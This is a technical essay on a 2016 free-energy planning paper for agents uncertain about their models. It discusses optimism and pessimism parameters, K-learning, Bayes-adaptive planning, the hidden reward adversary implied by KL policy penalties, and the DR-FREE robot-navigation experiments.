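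The second simulation ends long before the limit that the argument relies on. Its learners each collected at most about 40 observations, spread over four tiles. Even after 40 plays of a single gamble, an agent with β = 20 would overvalue it by about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

A bias does no harm once it is too small to change the agent's choice, but it can take a long time to shrink that far. An optimist with β = 400 and unlimited deliberation would play a fair coin about 900 times before switching to a safe action worth 0.2. At infinite β it would never switch, because a Dirichlet belief rules out no model.

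A pessimistic agent may never gather the data that would correct its belief. Suppose the gamble really wins 90% of the time and is therefore worth 0.8. An agent with β = −400 and a uniform belief values it at −0.98, so it prefers the safe action. If it deliberates perfectly, it never plays and never learns that it is wrong. A limit on deliberation helps because it makes the agent sometimes play by mistake. With α = 3 the agent does so in about 3% of its choices and slowly learns that the gamble is good. With α = 12 it plays less than once in a million choices.

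Optimistic agents can get stuck too, because a fixed β makes the bonus for an action depend only on how often the agent has tried it. If a coin wins 70% of the time, the gamble is worth 0.4, twice as much as the safe action. An agent with β = 5 still plays after one loss. But if it loses its first two plays, as 9% of such agents do, it values the gamble at −0.02 and, with unlimited deliberation, never plays again.

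A β that grows over time solves this problem. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) describes K-learning, an algorithm built on the same exponential average over a Bayesian belief. Its optimism parameter grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes $t$, so the bonus for an action the agent has tried $n$ times is proportional to $\sqrt{t}/n$. The bonus for a neglected action therefore rises until the agent tries it again.

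O'Donoghue proves that with this schedule, the total reward lost through learning, averaged over the worlds the agent considers possible, grows only about as fast as the square root of time. The 2016 paper has no such guarantee. K-learning also uses a single parameter for both optimism and the randomness of the policy, so the policy becomes less random as the agent learns, which removes the permanent loss caused by a fixed α.

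### The cost of averaging over models

Step 3 of the algorithm takes the most computation because, in every sweep, the program has to compute an integral over all possible sets of transition probabilities for each uncertain action. The integral has one dimension fewer than the number of possible next states, so a hundred possible next states require a 99-dimensional integral. Grau-Moya writes in the thesis that the method does not scale well, and suggests approximating the values with a deep neural network as an alternative to the sampling version.

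Replacing the integrals with random samples of models works well when β is small but poorly at β = 400, where nearly all of the exponential average comes from very unlikely models. For example, if a chance tile has four neighbours and one of them is worth 1 more than the others, most of the average comes from models that move the agent to that neighbour more than 99% of the time. A uniform belief produces such a model about once in a million draws, so an agent that drew a thousand samples would almost certainly miss them all and be far less optimistic than its β implies. K-learning replaces the integral with an upper bound, which amounts to adding a bonus to the reward and then solving an ordinary recursion with the average model.

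### A model redrawn at every step

In the objective of the 2016 paper, θ has a time index because the agent plans as if the world drew a new model from ψ at every step. Real chance tiles have fixed probabilities that the agent does not know, and faster computation would not remove this mismatch.

Benyamine and colleagues give a small example in which the value of a game depends on whether an unknown probability stays fixed or is redrawn every turn. An agent collects a reward of 1 and then gets another turn with that probability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. The game is worth 1.39 on average if the probability is fixed and 1.33 if it is redrawn. The fixed version is worth more because an agent that draws a high probability keeps it and can go on collecting for a long time.

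Planners often accept the redrawn model because it makes the problem tractable. *RASR* (2022), a paper on planning that is cautious about both risk and ambiguity, adopts it explicitly because it is easier to optimize. Benyamine and colleagues consider rules that score a policy by the probability distribution of its total return and never prefer a lower return to a higher one. They prove that the worst case and the best case are the only such rules that obey a Bellman recursion over states when the model is fixed but unknown, and that the average also does when the model is redrawn. The worst case, the best case and the average are the limits of the 2016 method at β = −∞, ∞ and 0, respectively.

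A finite β is not on the list because the caution it produces depends on the size of the stakes. For a gamble one step away, with γ = 0.9 and β = −5, applying the exponential formula once to the discounted payoff gives −0.46. The 2016 recursion applies the formula before discounting, which gives −0.49. The recursion gets around the theorem by applying the formula again at every step, a construction that Benyamine and colleagues call nested and describe as harder to interpret. The free energy of a state is therefore a chain of one-step tilts rather than the tilted value of the agent's total reward, so a given β has no simple meaning for the total.

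Redrawing also explains why the agent places no value on learning when it plans. If a new model is drawn at each visit, the agent cannot use the outcome of one visit to predict the next. In the second simulation, the agent learns only between plans.

A Bayes-adaptive planner corrects this by treating its own knowledge as part of the state. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes the construction, in which the state is the entire history of actions and observations. An action then leads to a new belief as well as a new position, and the planner can work out what that belief will be worth later.

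Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is difficult because there are so many possible beliefs. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) points out that the number is often infinite, and that an agent that keeps learning may never hold the same belief twice. The 2016 algorithm needs one value for each of the 81 tiles in its larger grid, whereas an exact Bayes-adaptive planner would need one for every combination of a tile and a possible record of pushes.

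## How a penalty acts as an adversary

The pessimistic agent in the 2016 paper plans as if an adversary were choosing its model, subject to a KL penalty for moving the model away from μ. Grau-Moya and colleagues deliberately included this adversary in the objective, and it disappears when β is positive.

The same objective contains a second adversary, which Grau-Moya et al. do not mention. This one alters the rewards instead of the model. It is the penalty for departing from the prior policy, written in another form, so it is present for every finite α above zero, whatever the sign of β.

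### A penalty rewritten as a game

Ortega and Lee (2014) found this reward adversary in single-step decisions, in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Their argument uses the standard fact that a convex (bowl-shaped) curve never falls below any of its tangent lines and touches one of them at every point, so the height of the highest tangent at each point is the height of the curve. The Legendre-Fenchel transform turns a curve into its list of tangents.

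The KL penalty is a convex function of the policy. A tangent to it is a linear function, which amounts to a fixed cost $C(a)$ for each action, averaged over the policy, plus a constant. Picking the highest tangent therefore means picking the costs that hurt the agent most. In the 2016 notation, the agent that maximizes free energy chooses the same policy as one that solves

$$\max_\pi \min_C \Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\big(v(a) - C(a)\big) + \sum_a \rho(a)\,e^{\alpha C(a)}\Big]$$

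The agent picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks an amount to subtract from the reward of each action. The second sum is the adversary's own penalty, which grows exponentially with the amounts it subtracts. Its best choice for action $a$ is $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$, minus a constant that is the same for every action. The adversary therefore subtracts the most from actions that deliberation has made much more likely than they were under the prior.

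Ortega and Lee also show that, at the solution, every action has the same value after the adversary's deductions. If the values differed, the agent would put all its probability on the best actions. The adversary would then gain nothing from its deductions on the unused actions, but would still be penalized for them. It could reduce that penalty by turning those deductions into ever larger bonuses, until the agent preferred the unused actions. The only stable outcome leaves the agent indifferent between all its actions, as in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

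The adversary gives the agent a reason to act at random. An agent that only maximizes expected reward never needs to randomize, because the best single action is at least as good as any mixture. But an adversary that sees the policy first can easily penalize a predictable agent.

The same method works for other penalties. If there is no penalty, the adversary cannot change anything. In Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, where an investor accepts a quadratic penalty for risk, the matching adversary also faces a quadratic penalty. Ortega and Lee treat only a single choice. As they point out, any sequence of decisions can be recast as one choice among complete plans, but this hides what happens at each step.

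### From one step to many

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), by Rob Brekelmans, Genewein, Grau-Moya, Ortega and others, gives the step-by-step version. A regularizer is a penalty added to an objective, and penalties on the policy are common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The 2022 paper uses β where the 2016 paper uses α, and π₀ where it uses ρ.

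Instead of a bill, they give the adversary a budget. In the 2016 symbols, it can subtract any amounts $\Delta r(a,s)$ from the rewards as long as, in every state,

$$\sum_a \rho(a|s)\,e^{\alpha \Delta r(a,s)} \le 1$$

A positive Δr lowers a reward, and a negative Δr raises it. The adversary can lower some rewards in a state only if it raises others. Because of the exponential, lowering a reward uses up more of the budget than raising one by the same amount gives back, so the average reward under the prior policy can never fall.

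For any permitted change,

$$\sum_a \pi\,\Delta r - \frac{1}{\alpha}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\rho) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_a \pi \log\frac{\rho\,e^{\alpha\Delta r}}{\pi} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_a \rho\,e^{\alpha\Delta r} \le 0$$

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. So no permitted change can reduce the agent's expected reward by more than its KL penalty, and the change $\Delta r = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$ reduces it by exactly that amount. The policy is therefore guaranteed, under any permitted change, an expected reward at least as high as the value of its penalized objective under the original rewards.

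The best policy is $\rho\,e^{\alpha(Q - F)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of an action and $F(s)$ is the free energy of the state. Its worst-case change is therefore $Q(s,a) - F(s)$, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage of an action. Subtracting the advantage leaves every action in a state worth $F(s)$, which extends Ortega and Lee's indifference to every state of a long problem. The worst-case change for a policy that is not optimal does not equalize the actions.

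Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the budget with a choice between rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and an even prior. At α = 1 the formulas give:

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability under the best policy | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| Worst-case change Δr | 0.139 | −0.161 |
| Altered reward | 0.961 | 0.961 |

Without the adversary, the agent would earn 0.972 on average, and the adversary reduces this by only 0.011. An agent that always took the first action would do much worse, because the adversary could cut its reward by up to 0.693, leaving 0.407.

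The agent is not always indifferent under other penalties. Brekelmans and colleagues extend the analysis to a family of divergences that includes KL, and under some of them the agent never takes one of the actions. In one example with the same two rewards, the agent always takes the first action, and the altered rewards are 1.05 and 0.95.

They also trained agents in a grid world with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the worst-case change lowers the reward for moving onto it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. With a weak penalty, the agent follows a nearly deterministic route. They mapped the worst-case changes and confirmed that these leave the agents indifferent, but they did not measure how well the agents perform when someone actually changes the rewards.

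### Whether a stronger penalty makes an agent more robust

Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine studied the same kind of robustness in 2021 and concluded that stronger regularization can make a policy less robust. Their agents received a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With a uniform prior, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty lead to the same policy, because the two objectives differ only by a constant, 1/α times the logarithm of the number of actions.

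The constant makes no difference to what the agent does, but it changes what the theorem promises. Eysenbach and Levine's budget leaves out the prior and requires $\sum_a e^{\alpha\Delta r} \le 1$. The original rewards break this rule, since with Δr = 0 the sum equals the number of actions. Only reward functions that are higher for every action satisfy it. For the two-action choice, the two versions compare as follows:

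| α | Probability of the better action | Limit on the cut to one reward (KL) | Guaranteed reward (KL) | Guaranteed reward (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 6.93 | 0.95 | 7.88 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

At α = 0.1, the entropy version guarantees 7.88, but only if the rewards have risen far above 1.1 and 0.8. As the penalty grows, the guaranteed value increases but applies to fewer reward functions. In the KL version, the set of permitted changes grows with the penalty, as Brekelmans and colleagues say it should. Both versions are mathematically correct and describe the same policy, but the KL version is more useful because it covers the original rewards and some cuts to them.

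However, "more robust" means only that the guarantee covers more reward functions. The guaranteed value falls as the penalty grows, which Brekelmans and colleagues acknowledge for their grid world. As α approaches 0, the agent just follows its prior, and its guaranteed value is at least 0.95 as long as the average of the two rewards does not fall. Choosing by coin toss gives the same guarantee. An agent that never deliberates is therefore the most robust if robustness is measured by the size of the set of reward functions covered.

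The set of permitted reward changes is also an odd description of what might go wrong, because it allows a large cut to one reward if the other rises enough but excludes a cut of 0.01 to both. Someone who uses a penalty for robustness should therefore check that the set includes the changes they fear.

### Whether the 2016 paper foreshadowed the result

The 2016 paper is arguably a forerunner of the 2022 paper. Two of its four authors worked on the later paper, and both papers use the same KL penalty on the policy. The 2016 paper also uses the same duality in its pessimistic case, to turn a worst case over beliefs into the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The 2022 paper applies the duality in the opposite direction, starting from a penalty and recovering a worst case over rewards.

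Comparing their planner with earlier robust planners, Grau-Moya and colleagues write that theirs also considers "robustness arising from the stochasticity in the policy". But they do not say what the policy would be robust against or how robust it would be. They do not derive a reward adversary, a set of permitted changes or a guarantee.

The dates are also evidence against the idea. Ortega and Lee published the one-step result two years before the 2016 paper, which does not cite them, although it cites several of Ortega's papers with Braun. Brekelmans and colleagues discuss Ortega and Lee at length. They do not cite the 2016 paper, though they do cite a 2018 paper by Grau-Moya and Leibfried. The 2022 result builds on Ortega and Lee and on 2021 work on regularization. The result applies to the objective used in the 2016 paper, and Grau-Moya and colleagues sensed one of the result's consequences.

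### An optimist with a hidden adversary

The 2016 planner's policy depends on the action values only after β has tilted them to reflect the agent's optimism or pessimism. Combining the two results, a step found in neither paper, therefore shows that the planner is protected against a reward adversary that acts on these tilted values.

The earlier optimist (α = 3, β = 5) values the gamble on the coin of unknown bias at 0.54 and the safe action at 0.2. The worst-case change lowers the gamble's reward by 0.13 and raises the safe action's by 0.21, which makes both worth 0.41. So this agent hedges against changes in reward even though it is optimistic about its model.

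The agent has no such protection against a bad model. A less favourable coin lowers the value of the gamble without changing the safe reward, but the budget allows one action's value to fall only if another's rises. The guarantee of 0.41 therefore holds only if the gamble is worth at least the 0.54 that the optimist assumed, which requires a coin that wins at least 77% of the time. With a fair coin, the agent earns 0.05 on average.

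For a pessimist, the two adversaries can change the gamble's value in opposite directions. At β = −5, the model adversary lowers it from 0 to −0.54. The agent now strongly prefers the safe action, but the reward adversary then cuts that action's value from 0.2 to 0.003 and raises the gamble's value to the same 0.003. The pessimist therefore gambles occasionally as a hedge against the chance that the safe reward is worse than it looks.

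### From a price to a fixed radius

Grau-Moya, Genewein, Ortega and others returned to ambiguity in another 2022 paper, *Beyond Bayes-Optimality*, which is about meta-learning. In meta-learning, an agent with memory trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Ordinary meta-learning tends to produce agents that are neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. The researchers changed how the training experience was generated and obtained agents that were sensitive to each. These agents acquired their sensitivity through training, whereas the 2016 planner's is written into its objective.

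*Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner called DR-FREE, whose objective is closer to the 2016 one. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind the free energy principle, is a coauthor, and the paper uses "free energy" in his sense, for a cost that the agent minimizes. This cost is an expected loss plus a KL divergence from a reference description of how the agent and its surroundings should behave. DR-FREE chooses the policy that minimizes the worst-case free energy over a set of environments. As in the 2016 paper, the result is a prior policy multiplied by an exponential, with lower probabilities for actions whose consequences are uncertain.

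The pessimistic 2016 planner and DR-FREE differ mainly in how they limit the model adversary. The 2016 planner lets the adversary choose any model, but applies a penalty that grows with the model's divergence from the trained one. DR-FREE allows only models within a fixed KL divergence of the trained one, a set called a KL ball. With the uniform belief about the coin, a ball with a radius of 1.30 nats leads to the same biased belief as β = −5, a 10% chance of winning. The ball planner values the gamble at −0.80, the full worst case, while the 2016 planner adds back the penalty and gets −0.54. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, the ball planner would still assume a 10% chance of winning, but the 2016 planner would assume 1%, because its penalty for a given divergence doesn't grow with the payoffs.

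The 2016 penalty applies to a belief about models, so its effect fades with data, whereas the ball in DR-FREE surrounds the prediction of the next state. An agent that knew a coin was fair, but planned with a ball of 0.1 nats around that prediction, would assume a 28% chance of winning and value the gamble at −0.44. It would stay this cautious until someone reduced the radius. The radius is an input to DR-FREE and can vary with the state and action. Shafiei and colleagues leave learning it to future work.

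In their main experiment, Shafiei and colleagues sent small wheeled robots across a 3-by-2-metre arena with obstacles. They trained the model on data with a deliberate error, which shifted each recorded position by a tenth of the robot's previous coordinates. DR-FREE reached the goal in every run, while the same kind of planner without the ball crashed unless the straight path was clear. With a correct model, the planner succeeded even when the ball's radius was zero, which is good evidence that the model error caused the crashes.

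MaxDiff, a rival method that favours varied movement, had a success rate of only 25% to about 40% across 12 starting positions when it planned a short way ahead, but succeeded from all 12 at its best settings. DR-FREE was also slower, taking 0.22 seconds per action compared with 0.02 for MaxDiff.

The radius had to be set carefully. Shafiei and colleagues made it larger the further the robot was from its goal, so it also guided the robot toward the goal. When they increased the radius by 50% and removed its upper limit, avoiding doubtful predictions outweighed avoiding obstacles, and the policy steered the robot into an obstacle.

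In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk forward for 1,000 steps. Over 30 runs per method, DR-FREE had the highest average reward, and none of its runs ended early because of a fall or similar failure. The planner without the ball failed in 6% of runs, MaxDiff in 20%, and a third rival in 23%.

The 2016 paper combined a KL penalty on the policy with a worst case over models near a reference before DR-FREE did, and in this respect it anticipated DR-FREE more closely than it anticipated the hidden adversary of 2022. Shafiei and colleagues do not cite it, and they write that they know of no other free-energy account that covers their setting. Their statement is consistent with the 2016 paper, which has no fixed ball and whose adversary does not act on a divergence between the environment and a reference description.
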